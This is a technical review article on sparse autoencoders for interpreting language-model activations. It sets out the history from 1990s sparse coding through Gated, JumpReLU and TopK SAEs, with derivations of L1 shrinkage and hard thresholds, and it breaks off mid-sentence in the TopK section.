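# Rediscovery of early sparse autoencoder ideas in language-model interpretability

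## Sparse autoencoders before 2015 and after 2022

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that encodes an input as a few active hidden units and then rebuilds the input from them. Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers developed the idea on images between the mid-1990s and the mid-2010s. Interpretability researchers, a different community that tries to explain how a trained model arrives at its output, took it up around 2022. They needed a way to split a language model's activations (the lists of numbers computed at each layer for each token, or word fragment) into parts that a person could understand. SAEs came into wide use for this in 2023, and researchers soon found five problems: hidden-unit activations that are too small, an arbitrary level of sparsity, units that never activate, encoders that miss the best code, and weak baselines. Versions of several of these problems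 had come up before 2015, which raises the question of how much of the later work was new.

According to *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), sparse autoencoders have changed relatively little from "the original recipe from decades ago".

### The network and its loss

Take an activation vector x with n entries and an SAE with m hidden units. The encoder computes a code f, which has one number per unit:

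f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

Each row of the matrix W_e belongs to one unit and picks out a direction in the input. The vector b_e holds one bias per unit, and ReLU sets negative values to zero, so a unit is either silent or positively active. The decoder then rebuilds the input:

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The columns of W_d are the dictionary. Each active unit adds its dictionary vector, scaled by its activation, to the reconstruction. The offset b_d, which the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back, captures what the inputs have in common. If m is larger than n, the dictionary is overcomplete, meaning it has more vectors than the input has dimensions.

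Training adjusts all of these weights to minimize a loss, averaged over the data:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the absolute activations times a constant λ that the researcher picks. The aim is to keep L0, the number of active units, low. Gradient descent can't minimize L0 directly because small changes to the weights leave the count unchanged, so researchers use the L1 norm as a workable substitute.

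Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, use exactly this form but also require every dictionary vector to have length one. Without this constraint, training could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by doubling the length of each dictionary vector and halving each activation. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, normalize their dictionary for the same reason, though their encoder and decoder share a weight matrix.

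Sparse coding has the same objective and no encoder. It holds the dictionary fixed and, for each input separately, searches for the code that minimizes the loss:

f*(x) = argmin over f of ‖x − W_d f‖² + λ‖f‖₁

Once it has codes for a batch of inputs, the algorithm adjusts the dictionary to reduce the remaining error, then computes new codes. The search for codes can take many steps per input. An SAE replaces it with one matrix multiplication, which uses the same weights for every input, and a ReLU. Bricken and colleagues describe their encoder as a linear, amortized approximation to more powerful sparse coding algorithms. It is "amortized" because training does the work of the search once, in advance.

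### Visual cortex and image classifiers

Sparse coding began as a theory about the brain. Simple cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals respond to small, oriented patterns of light and dark at a particular scale. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field asked whether an efficient code for natural scenes would have the same properties. Principal component analysis, the standard method for finding the main directions of variation in data, produces patterns that spread over the whole image and do not resemble what physiologists record. Olshausen and Field conjectured that each image combines a few elements from a large set, and they defined a loss function that adds a sparseness term to the squared error. They tried three sparseness terms, including the absolute value (the L1 penalty), and got similar results with all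 three.

Olshausen and Field trained on ten photographs of the American northwest, cut into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. For each patch, an optimizer searched for the best coefficients. The algorithm updated the dictionary of 192 vectors after every 100 patches and settled after about 4,000 updates. Nearly all the vectors came out localized, oriented and tuned to one scale. Simple cells share these properties, though the measurements matched less closely. The vectors' average spatial-frequency bandwidth was 1.1 octaves, against about 1.5 for simple cells, and the patterns were 1.3 times as long as wide, against about 2. Olshausen and Field also had to keep the vectors from drifting in length, so they rescaled each one to keep the variance of all coefficients equal. The unit-norm constraint serves the same purpose in an SAE.

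The 1996 algorithm already allowed for overcomplete dictionaries, and *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) focused on them. The vectors in an overcomplete dictionary overlap, so many different codes reconstruct the same image equally well, and the sparseness term determines which one is used.

Earlier methods were slow, and between 2006 and 2011 groups around Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng, and Geoffrey Hinton looked for faster ways to get sparse features, mostly as inputs for image classifiers. Makhzani and Frey (2014), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, divide the results into two lines of work. In the first, Karol Gregor and LeCun, and separately Koray Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, trained an encoder to predict the sparse codes directly. In the second, Honglak Lee and colleagues, and then Vinod Nair and Hinton, trained networks with a penalty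 that keeps each hidden unit's average activity close to a low target. As Makhzani and Frey point out, this penalty controls how often a unit is active over the whole dataset but does not guarantee sparsity for any single input. For example, a target of 5 per cent activity is met even if every unit is active on the same 5 per cent of images.

Makhzani and Frey's own method was simpler. Their autoencoder computes all the hidden activations, keeps the k largest, and sets the rest to zero, with no sparsity penalty. They tested it on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on small NORB, a set of photographs of 50 toys in five categories. They reported better classification than denoising autoencoders, networks trained with dropout, and restricted Boltzmann machines, the main competing methods at the time. They also looked at pictures of what the units had learned and noticed that the pen strokes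 on MNIST grew longer as k fell. But they used classification accuracy on validation data to choose how many units to keep at test time, and kept more than k when that slightly improved accuracy.

### Why superposition led back to dictionaries

Interpretability researchers reached the same mathematics from a different starting point. Language models mostly can't be understood neuron by neuron, which is the natural way to analyze a neural network. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, for example, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

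Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, proposed an explanation called superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input that a network represents, and the hypothesis assumes that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but for a great many that are nearly perpendicular, and networks would use these for the extra features. The drawback is interference, in which one active feature looks like slight activity in others whose directions are not exactly perpendicular to its own.

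Storing more features than there are dimensions causes less interference when the features are sparse. Two features can share a single dimension, one pointing up and the other down, and a ReLU can recover either one cleanly when the other is inactive. If each is active on 1 per cent of inputs, independently of the other, both are active on only one input in ten thousand. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect of sparsity in very small networks trained to compress synthetic features x into a shorter vector h = Wx and recover them as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). With five features, two dimensions and dense data, the network kept the two most important features and dropped the other three. As the features were made sparser, it began to store additional ones, at first in opposed pairs. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much would carry over to real models.

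But if the hypothesis holds, individual neurons are the wrong thing to look at, and each activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a long unknown list. Finding that list is dictionary learning, the problem Olshausen and Field had posed for image patches. With 512 measured numbers and 4,096 unknown activations, infinitely many codes fit, and only the knowledge that most activations are zero narrows them down. Mathematicians have studied this problem for decades as compressed sensing. Its exact form is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general.

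An alternative was to train language models without superposition. Bricken and colleagues tried this and gave up on it, because neurons were still polysemantic even when activations were forced to be so sparse that only one neuron fired at a time. A small calculation shows why. Suppose four mutually exclusive, equally common features each predict a different next token, and the model has one on-off neuron. If the neuron fires for only the first feature, the model is certain in that case and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for two of the features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training favors the polysemantic neuron because its loss is lower, so the decomposition had to be done after training, outside the language model.

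### Recovering features that someone planted

In 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, working at the AI safety company Conjecture, tested whether an SAE finds the right directions or merely some directions that reconstruct the data well. They used synthetic data for which they knew the answer. *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* begins with 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space, which serve as the true features. To make each data point, the researchers drew a small random subset of these features, about five on average, gave each a random positive strength, and added up the scaled vectors. The SAE was trained only on these sums. The researchers made some features much more common than others and let some tend to occur together, as is presumably true of real features.

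They scored recovery by mean max cosine similarity (MMCS). Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. For each true feature g in the set G, one finds the closest vector d in the learned dictionary D, and then averages:

MMCS = (1/|G|) Σ_{g∈G} max_{d∈D} cos(g, d)

A score of 1 means that every planted feature has an exact counterpart in the dictionary. The plain SAE scored close to 1 when λ was between roughly 0.03 and 0.3 and the dictionary was one to eight times as large as the true number of features. This slightly surprised Conjecture's researchers, who had reason to doubt it in advance because an SAE can reconstruct data well without recovering the true features. When λ was too low, their SAEs reconstructed the data accurately from the wrong vectors.

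Olshausen and Field had run the same kind of check in 1996, on artificial images composed of sparse pixels, gratings or small wave patterns, and their algorithm had recovered the components too. The later experiment showed that a single feedforward pass is enough, at least when the data are constructed to satisfy the method's assumptions. MMCS is also a lenient score because it counts only the best match for each true feature, so adding duplicates or junk to a dictionary doesn't lower it.

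The real language model, with six layers and about 31 million parameters, had no planted features to compare against. The researchers therefore looked for three indirect signs that had indicated the right settings on the toy data: dead units appearing once the dictionary outgrew the number of features, a plateau in the loss as λ rose, and agreement between dictionaries of different sizes. They reasoned that dictionaries would be unlikely to agree unless they were correct, since a dictionary can be wrong in many ways. The language model's plots differed too much from the toy plots to show which settings were right. Sharkey later called these results underwhelming and strongly suspected that the SAEs had not been trained for long enough.

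### A one-layer transformer

By October 2023, Bricken and colleagues had run a much larger experiment on a much simpler model. They trained a transformer (the standard architecture of language models) with a single layer on 100 billion tokens of text, then trained SAEs on the activations of that layer's MLP, a block of 512 neurons. They collected activation vectors from 250 tokens in each of 40 million passages and trained each SAE on about 8 billion of these vectors, without repeats. The dictionaries ranged from 512 units, or one per neuron, to 131,072, or 256 per neuron. Most of the close analysis concerned a dictionary of 4,096 units.

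They had tried classic dictionary learning first, but preferred the SAE partly because it scales easily to billions of data points. They also worried that an iterative search might be too strong. It could find features in the activations that the model itself could never use, because the model has only matrix multiplications and simple nonlinearities. This is a sensible worry for anyone trying to explain a model's computation, but it is unlikely to have occurred to someone building an image classifier.

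The unit that Bricken and colleagues document best responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which this unit is active, and 98 per cent of those on which it is strongly active. Subtracting the unit's contribution makes the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. An SAE trained on a second transformer, identical except for its random starting point, contains a unit whose activations correlate with the first unit's at 0.91. This is strong evidence for this one unit, and it was possible to gather because Unicode defines which characters are Arabic. Bricken and colleagues chose their detailed cases partly because they could be checked this easily. No comparable list exists for checking a unit that seems to respond to text about fantasy games.

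### No agreed ground truth

Researchers in the first period could check their results against data from outside the model. Olshausen and Field could compare their learned features with recordings from simple cells. Makhzani and Frey could measure classification error on labelled digits, and a drop counted as progress whether or not anyone understood a single unit. Classification accuracy does not establish that the features are correct, but everyone in the field accepted it as a measure of success.

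Bricken and colleagues looked for an equivalent for language models and reported finding nothing satisfactory. They first hoped to choose the dictionary that described the data most compactly, measured in total information. But this total was sometimes lower for codes with hundreds of active units than for much sparser ones, and it did not generally track how interpretable the units seemed. They relied instead on reading examples by hand, counting how often units fired, checking reconstruction error, and returning to toy data.

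Cunningham and colleagues automated the interpretation of units. A language model is given text on which a unit is active, writes a short description, and then uses the description to predict the unit's activations on other text. The unit's score is the correlation between its predicted and actual activations. The first five units in one of their dictionaries scored between −0.11 and 0.57. The score measures how easy a unit is to describe, not whether the language model being studied uses it, so it can be misleading. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports broadly similar quality metrics for SAEs on trained transformers and on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing.

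The same technique can face a different test in each period. Makhzani and Frey could try several values of k and keep the one that misclassified the fewest digits. An interpretability researcher who raises the sparsity penalty λ gets a sparser code but a worse reconstruction, and has no universally accepted third measure for judging whether the trade was worthwhile.

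## Why an L1 penalty makes feature activations too small

Some of the reconstruction error that an L1 penalty causes comes with no increase in sparsity. Training can lower the penalty either by switching units off or by shrinking the activations of units that stay on. The second doesn't change L0, the number of active units, but it makes the SAE underestimate how strongly a feature is present. Researchers call this error shrinkage or feature suppression.

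### A single unit

Suppose that an input contains one feature of strength g > 0, and that the dictionary already has the right vector for it, with length one. All that remains is to choose the activation a that minimizes

(a − g)² + c|a|

where c plays the part of λ. For positive a the derivative is 2(a − g) + c, which is zero at a = g − c/2. If g is less than c/2, that value is negative and the lowest loss is at a = 0 instead. The solution is therefore

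a = max(g − c/2, 0)

With c = 0.4, a feature of strength 1 gets an activation of 0.8. An activation of 1 would have no squared error and a penalty of 0.4, while 0.8 has a squared error of 0.04 and a penalty of 0.32, for a lower total of 0.36. A feature of strength 0.3 gets 0.1, and one of strength 0.2 gets 0. Every active unit loses the same 0.2, so weak features lose the largest share of their strength. The feature's frequency makes no difference because it multiplies both terms of the average loss equally.

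A ReLU encoder can produce this solution exactly. If a unit's encoder weights measure g correctly, a bias of −c/2 subtracts the required amount and the ReLU sets negative results to zero. The decoder can't compensate with a longer dictionary vector because dictionary vectors must have unit norm. Overlap between dictionary vectors changes how much the activations shrink. For example, if two active units have vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.5, each activation shrinks by 0.13 rather than 0.2.

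An L0 penalty, unlike an L1 penalty, adds a fixed amount k to the loss for each active unit, however large its activation. Shrinking a nonzero activation therefore doesn't reduce the penalty, so the best value for an active unit is g, which gives a loss of k. Leaving the unit off gives a loss of g², so activating it lowers the loss when g is greater than √k. With k = 0.04, this cutoff is 0.2, the same as in the L1 example.

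| True strength g | Activation with L1 penalty, c = 0.4 | Activation with L0 penalty, k = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 or 0.2 (equal loss) |

Statisticians call the L1 rule a soft threshold and the L0 rule a hard threshold. As the input passes the cutoff, the soft threshold's output rises continuously from zero, while the hard threshold's output jumps from zero to 0.2. Gradient descent works poorly with that jump, and most of the technical work in later SAEs went into getting around it.

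### The lasso and its corrections

With the dictionary fixed, finding a sparse code is a regression problem. The input vector is the outcome, the dictionary vectors are the explanatory variables, and the activations are the coefficients. In *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, Tibshirani (1996) proposed limiting the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero. He called the method the lasso, for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator". When the explanatory variables are perpendicular and have length one, the lasso solution is a soft threshold, which David Donoho and Iain Johnstone had already proposed for removing noise from signals.

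In regression, shrinkage can help because estimates from a few noisy observations tend to be unstable, and smaller coefficients often predict new data better. The lecture notes *Signal Subspaces and Sparsity* derive the soft threshold by assuming that the true values follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. Under that assumption, the most probable true value is closer to zero than the noisy measurement. An interpretability researcher with billions of activation vectors needs shrinkage less, and wants to know how strong each feature is.

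Statisticians also wanted to select variables without shrinking the large coefficients. Jianqing Fan and Runze Li proposed a family of penalties that do this in *Variable selection via nonconcave penalized likelihood and its oracle properties* (2001). The best known, SCAD (smoothly clipped absolute deviation), rises like an L1 penalty near zero and then levels off, so a large coefficient can grow without increasing the penalty. Fan and Li could therefore select variables and estimate their coefficients in one step. They proved that with a suitable penalty strength their estimators do as well as if the correct variables were known in advance. *Smoothly clipped absolute deviation on high dimensions* lists continuity, sparsity and unbiasedness among SCAD's properties. A soft threshold has the first two but is biased, while a hard threshold gives sparse estimates that are accurate above its cutoff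 but is not continuous. SCAD's drawback is that it is harder to optimize, and an algorithm may settle in a local minimum.

Hui Zou's adaptive lasso (2006) keeps the L1 penalty but divides the penalty on each coefficient by a first estimate of that coefficient. In the example with c = 0.4, a coefficient first estimated at 5 would lose only 0.04, while one first estimated at 0.3 would go to zero. A more direct correction uses the lasso only to choose the variables, then refits the regression on them. The relaxed lasso refits with a weaker penalty, and the post-lasso refits with none. In the one-unit example, post-lasso refitting turns 0.8 back into 1 and 0.1 back into 0.3 and leaves the third feature at zero, so the combined result is a hard threshold.

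### Deciding whether a unit is active, and how much

Two designs from before 2015 avoid shrinkage by construction. One is spike-and-slab sparse coding, which Ian Goodfellow, Aaron Courville and Yoshua Bengio published in 2012. Each hidden variable is the product of a binary "spike" h and a real-valued "slab" s, so the reconstruction is W_d(h ⊙ s), where ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The spike's prior probability determines how rare a feature is, and the slab's separate distribution governs its size. A researcher can therefore make features rarer without making them weaker, which a Laplace distribution does not allow. But finding the code for an input requires estimating all the spikes and slabs together by repeated approximation.

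Konda, Memisevic and Krueger (2014), in *Zero-bias autoencoders and the benefits of co-adapting features*, built a similar separation into an ordinary autoencoder. They had noticed that the usual ways of regularizing an autoencoder, such as corrupting its inputs or adding a penalty, tend to produce hidden units with large negative biases. They attributed these biases to a hidden unit's two roles, which are to select a weight vector for the reconstruction and to supply its coefficient. A negative bias helps with selection by keeping the unit inactive on most inputs, but it also makes the coefficient too small when the unit is active.

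A small example shows the effect. Their autoencoder encodes and decodes with the same weight vector. Let this vector have length 1.25 and let the bias be −0.45. An input of length 1 in the same direction produces an activation of 1.25 − 0.45 = 0.8 and a reconstruction of 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, which is perfect. But an input of length 2 comes back as 2.56, and one of length 0.5 comes back as 0.22. The unit gets exactly one point on the line right. For several active ReLU units, with weight vectors W_S and biases b, the perfectly reconstructed inputs satisfy

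(W_S W_Sᵀ − I)x = −W_S b

Konda and colleagues argue from this equation that an autoencoder with negative biases behaves much like a clustering algorithm. It learns typical points, and its units can't combine to cover a region with many dimensions.

Their remedy was an activation function they called TRec, for "truncated rectified". With z = w·x and no bias, it is

TRec(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

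This is a hard threshold, as Konda and colleagues observe. If the weight vector has length one, the unit exactly reconstructs any input that points in its direction and has length above θ. They set θ to 1 for all units in most experiments and trained on squared error alone, with no sparsity penalty. Gradient descent could not have tuned θ, because the derivative of a yes-or-no decision is zero wherever it exists. They ignored the jump at the threshold and trained only the weights.

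The method helped most on data that vary in many independent ways. On videos of randomly placed rotating dots, an autoencoder of this type with 100 hidden units learned patterns representing rotation, while a contractive autoencoder, a standard alternative, learned nothing distinguishable from noise. On Hollywood2, a set of film clips of human actions, TRec features reached an average precision of 50.4, against 45.2 for the contractive autoencoder and 41.0 for k-means clustering. On small color photographs the gain almost vanished, with 64.1 per cent accuracy against 63.9 after further training.

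At test time, however, Konda and colleagues removed the threshold and used a plain ReLU without a bias. They wanted sparsity during training because it leads to better weights, but not afterwards, because a classifier does better with more active units. Interpretability researchers do need few active units at test time, so that they have a short list to read. The diagnosis and the activation function therefore carry over to interpretability, but not the way Konda and colleagues used the trained network. *How far can we go without convolution* (2015) repeats the diagnosis, describing the biases that sparsity requires as not optimal for the representation.

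### Refitting a trained SAE

In February 2024, Wright and Lee Sharkey, who had also worked on the Conjecture experiments, looked for shrinkage in SAEs for Pythia-70m, a small open language model. They trained an SAE with 2,048 units on the output of each of the model's six layers. Each output is a vector of 512 numbers per token, and their loss divides the squared error by 512. By the one-unit derivation, their penalty of 0.002 should therefore reduce every active unit by about 0.5. In the first five layers, the reconstructions were on average between 84 and 89 per cent as long as the inputs. In the last layer, they were over 99 per cent as long.

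In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) point out that an imperfect reconstruction is shorter than its input even without shrinkage, because the parts it misses add nothing to its length. If an SAE with no shrinkage missed 19 per cent of the squared length, its reconstructions would keep 81 per cent of the squared length, and so 90 per cent of the length. The length ratios that Wright and Sharkey measured could therefore come partly from features missing from the dictionary rather than from shrinkage.

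Wright and Sharkey's second experiment is better evidence. They froze each encoder so that the same units stayed active on each input, then trained the decoder further without the L1 penalty, along with a new scaling factor for each unit. Squared error fell by about 9 per cent. They also put the reconstructions back into the language model and measured its perplexity, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting the next token. The refit closed 24 per cent of the gap between the perplexity with reconstructions and the perplexity with the original activations. Training only the scaling factors reduced the error by 6 per cent and the gap by 16 per cent. Continuing to train the original SAE for the same length of time changed almost nothing. They kept the encoder frozen because many more units became active when they trained it too.

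According to the one-unit derivation, units with weak activations need the largest scaling factors, and how often a unit is active should not matter. In the layer that Wright and Sharkey examined closely, weak units did need more scaling, with a correlation of −0.71 between the factor and the logarithm of activation strength. But units that were active more often also needed more scaling, with a correlation of 0.79, so the simple subtraction in the derivation can't fully explain the scaling factors.

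This is roughly the post-lasso, which selects variables with the penalty and then estimates their coefficients without it. The post-lasso computes fresh coefficients for each regression, whereas Wright and Sharkey learned one factor per unit and applied it to every input. Shrinkage subtracts a fixed amount from each activation, and no single factor can reverse that for activations of every size. With c = 0.4, shrinkage reduces 1 to 0.8 and 0.3 to 0.1. A factor of 1.25 restores 0.8 to 1 but raises 0.1 only to 0.125. Their remedy was therefore a weaker form of an old idea, and it was weaker because they wanted to keep an encoder that takes little compute.

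### Gated SAEs

Two months later, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, proposed to prevent shrinkage during training. Their Gated SAE has one path that decides which units are active and another that sets the activations:

f̃(x) = 1[W_gate(x − b_d) + b_gate > 0] ⊙ ReLU(W_mag(x − b_d) + b_mag)

The expression in brackets is 1 for each unit whose gate is open and 0 for the rest. To avoid doubling the size of the encoder, the team set each row of W_mag to the corresponding row of W_gate multiplied by exp(r), where r is a number learned for each unit. The two paths therefore use the same direction for each unit and differ only in scale and bias.

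Writing π for the gate's value before the yes-or-no decision, W_gate(x − b_d) + b_gate, the loss is

L = ‖x − x̂(f̃)‖² + λ‖ReLU(π)‖₁ + ‖x − x̂_frozen(ReLU(π))‖²

The L1 penalty now applies to π and not to the activations that enter the reconstruction. It still shrinks π, but this does no harm as long as the gate opens on the right inputs. The third term is needed because no gradient passes through the gate's yes-or-no decision. Without it, the gate's bias would respond only to the penalty, and every gate would eventually close. The third term trains π to reconstruct the input too, using a frozen copy of the decoder so that the shrunken values don't distort the dictionary. Unfreezing the copy made the results worse.

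To measure shrinkage without the confusion over missing features, Rajamanoharan and colleagues look for the number γ that makes x̂/γ the best possible rescaling of the reconstructions:

γ = E‖x̂‖² / E[x̂·x]

where E is the average over inputs. An SAE without shrinkage has γ = 1, and one whose reconstructions are systematically too small has γ < 1. On a one-layer model and on Pythia-2.8B, Gated SAEs stayed close to 1, while ordinary SAEs fell further below 1 as λ rose. For one layer of Gemma-7B, a Google model, an ordinary SAE with about 46 active units per token had a γ of 0.87, and one with about 10 had 0.77. The measure is less tidy on that model than the theory suggests. Several ordinary SAEs had values above 1, and one whose units were mostly dead had 2.18.

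The main result is that Gated SAEs need half as many active units for a comparable reconstruction. The team measured reconstruction by loss recovered, which is 100 per cent if the language model predicts text as well with the reconstructions as with the real activations, and 0 per cent if it does no better than with zeros in their place. Training a Gated SAE takes up to 50 per cent more computation, so the team gave the ordinary SAEs 50 per cent more units to make the comparison fair. The conference version, *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, claims the halving only "at many sites" (places in the network from which the team took activations). On Gemma-7B, Gated SAEs did better at all but one of the MLP and residual-stream sites.

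Better reconstruction could have made the units harder to understand, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran a blinded study. Raters saw examples of text that activated each of 342 units, without knowing which type of SAE the unit came from, and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether it was interpretable. With these answers scored 2, 1 and 0, Gated SAEs averaged 0.13 higher (90 per cent confidence interval 0 to 0.26, p = 0.06), and the team concludes only that the two types are similarly interpretable. Nearly all of the advantage came from the outputs of MLP blocks, where the difference was 0.40. The raters were all team members or their colleagues, and because of a technical problem they could see which site in the model some of the Gemma units came from.

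To test how much of the gain comes from correcting shrinkage, the team took an ordinary SAE, froze its directions, and learned a new scale and bias for each unit's activation without changing which units were active. Because this can add back a constant as well as multiply, it matches the post-lasso better than Wright and Sharkey's scaling factors do. It removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to the Gated SAE. Most of the gain must then come from better encoder and dictionary vectors, which an SAE fails to learn if the L1 penalty distorts its activations throughout training. The team also concedes that ordinary SAEs have many barely active units, which inflate L0, and that setting such weak activations to zero after training might close some of the gap.

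The idea of separating which features are active from how strongly they activate predates 2024. Spike-and-slab sparse coding uses the product h ⊙ s, where h selects the active features and s sets their sizes, and Konda and colleagues designed TRec because a hidden unit has these same two roles. The training method was new in 2024. It penalizes only the gate and uses a frozen decoder to train the gate to select features that can reconstruct the input. Konda and colleagues picked TRec's threshold by hand, so they had no penalty to restrict to the gate.

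### JumpReLU

Sharing the encoder's directions brings the Gated SAE even closer to TRec. Consider one unit and leave out b_d. Its gate opens when w·x + b_gate > 0, and its magnitude path computes z = ρ w·x + b_mag, where ρ = exp(r). Multiplying the gate's condition by ρ and then adding b_mag − ρ b_gate to both sides gives

z > b_mag − ρ b_gate

Call the right-hand side θ. If θ is positive, the unit outputs z when z is greater than θ and zero otherwise:

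JumpReLU_θ(z) = z · H(z − θ)

where H is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. With ρ = 2, b_gate = −0.5 and b_mag = 0, for instance, θ is 1. An input with w·x = 0.4 leaves the unit silent, and one with w·x = 0.6 produces the full 1.2. The function is the same as TRec, as Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, acknowledge, except that an SAE keeps a bias inside z and has a separate threshold for each unit.

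*Jumping Ahead* drops the two paths and uses JumpReLU directly, for a reason close to the 2014 argument about negative biases. A unit's z is often slightly positive when its feature is absent, because other features interfere. Lowering a ReLU's bias removes these false positives but also reduces every correct activation. JumpReLU's separate threshold removes the false positives without changing the activations above it.

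The team also replaced the L1 penalty with the L0 penalty itself:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

For a single unit with a perfect encoder, the best threshold for this loss is √λ, the hard threshold derived above. The difficulty is finding good thresholds for a whole dictionary, since a single input gives θ no gradient. Over many inputs, though, some values of z always lie near θ, and the average loss changes smoothly. Raising unit i's threshold slightly switches the unit off on those inputs, which saves λ each time but adds reconstruction error. The gradient of the average loss is

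∂E[L]/∂θᵢ = (E[2θᵢ dᵢ·(x − x̂) | zᵢ = θᵢ] − λ) · pᵢ(θᵢ)

where dᵢ is the unit's dictionary vector and pᵢ(θᵢ) is the density of inputs right at the threshold. The expectation is the average reconstruction benefit of keeping the unit on at the threshold. If this benefit is less than λ, gradient descent raises the threshold. If it is greater, the threshold falls. The team estimates the gradient from inputs whose z falls in a narrow window around θ. In practice this means substituting a made-up slope for the jump during training, a technique known as a straight-through estimator.

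On Gemma 2 9B, a later Google model, JumpReLU SAEs with 131,000 units reconstructed activations better than Gated SAEs at the same L0. They matched or slightly beat TopK SAEs, which don't use an L1 penalty. Human raters found units of all three types about equally interpretable. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call the result a mild improvement. However, JumpReLU SAEs have more units that are active on over 10 per cent of tokens than Gated SAEs do. Such units tend to be harder to interpret, but they make up less than 0.06 per cent of the total.

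Neither the hard threshold nor its use as an activation function in an autoencoder was new, but Konda and colleagues couldn't learn θ and used one value for all units. Learning 131,000 thresholds, each balanced against the reconstruction error it causes, is a real addition to their method. It matters more for interpretability because the thresholds stay in place after training.

SAE researchers have made less use of the other statistical remedy, a penalty that levels off. Anthropic's researchers tried one based on the tanh function in February 2024, and the Gated SAE team cites their update as a warning that SAEs can score well on sparsity and reconstruction but still fail at interpretability tasks. The L0 penalty has stayed in use longer. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025), which compares SAE units with single neurons as a way to analyze language models, describes JumpReLU SAEs with an L0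 penalty in their loss. TopK and its variants are the main alternative without a penalty, and the ReLU with an L1 penalty is now used mostly as a baseline for newer designs.

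## Choosing how many features may be active

Researchers who train an SAE with an L1 or L0 penalty set the penalty strength λ and find out only afterwards how many units are active on a typical input. They may have to train several SAEs to reach a particular number. A k-sparse autoencoder has no λ. The researcher sets the number of active units directly, but the method gives no reason to prefer one number over another.

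### The k-sparse autoencoder

Makhzani and Frey used a single matrix W for both encoding and decoding. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Compute z = Wᵀx + b, without a ReLU.
2. Keep the k largest entries of z and set the rest to zero.
3. Reconstruct the input as x̂ = Wz + b′ and measure the squared error.
4. Pass the gradient back through the k surviving units only, and update the weights.

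The network's only nonlinearity keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, for example, the values (0.9, 0.1, 0.6, −0.3) become the code (0.9, 0, 0.6, 0). No penalty shrinks the two values that are kept, and the other two units receive no gradient from this input.

Makhzani and Frey tried keeping more than k units active at test time. The best results came from 75 units on MNIST, after training with k = 25, and from 300 on NORB, after training with k = 150. They cite a 2011 observation by Adam Coates and Andrew Ng that classifiers often do better when the encoding rule differs from the one used to learn the dictionary.

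The units represented larger features as k decreased. With 1,000 units trained on MNIST, they represented very local fragments of digits at k = 100, longer strokes at k = 40, and features so large at k = 10 that they no longer divided a digit into parts. To measure the effect of k, Makhzani and Frey froze the features and trained a linear classifier on them.

| Data | Units | k | Test error | Best competing method |
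|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 | 40 | 1.54% | 1.60% |
| MNIST | 1,000 | 25 | 1.35% | 1.60% |
| MNIST | 1,000 | 10 | 2.10% | 1.60% |
| NORB | 4,000 | 200 | 10.4% | 9.5% |
| NORB | 4,000 | 150 | 8.6% | 9.5% |
| NORB | 4,000 | 75 | 9.5% | 9.5% |

Whether the method beat its competitors depended on k. At k = 10 on MNIST it did worse than all of them, and at k = 200 on NORB it lost to both the denoising and dropout autoencoders. Some differences were small. On MNIST, the results for k = 25 and k = 40 differed by 19 images out of 10,000.

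Makhzani and Frey argued that large k gave poor results because a linear classifier can't combine very local features well enough. They suggested using such features to initialize a deeper network, which can combine them better. So the best k depended on which model the features were for. The choice of k also mattered less when they trained the encoder weights further on the labels, which changed the features. The error on MNIST was then 1.08 per cent, compared with 1.05 per cent for the dropout autoencoder.

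### TopK on GPT-4

In June 2024, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI applied the same selection rule to language models. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), they credit Makhzani and Frey for the rule and call it TopK. They also kept the plain squared error with no sparsity penalty. Their SAE has separate encoder and decoder weights, initialized to point in the same directions, and an auxiliary loss to prevent dead units. They note that without an encoder bias, a TopK SAE is equivalent to a JumpReLU SAE whose threshold changes with each input so that exactly k units exceed it. In their comparisons, TopK reconstructed activations better than a ReLU with an L1 penalty at the same L0, and its advantage grew with dictionary size. Gated SAEs did about as well as TopK.

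Because k was under direct control, the team could measure how reconstruction depends on it. They trained SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4's activations and fitted a formula for the error with n units, of which k are active:

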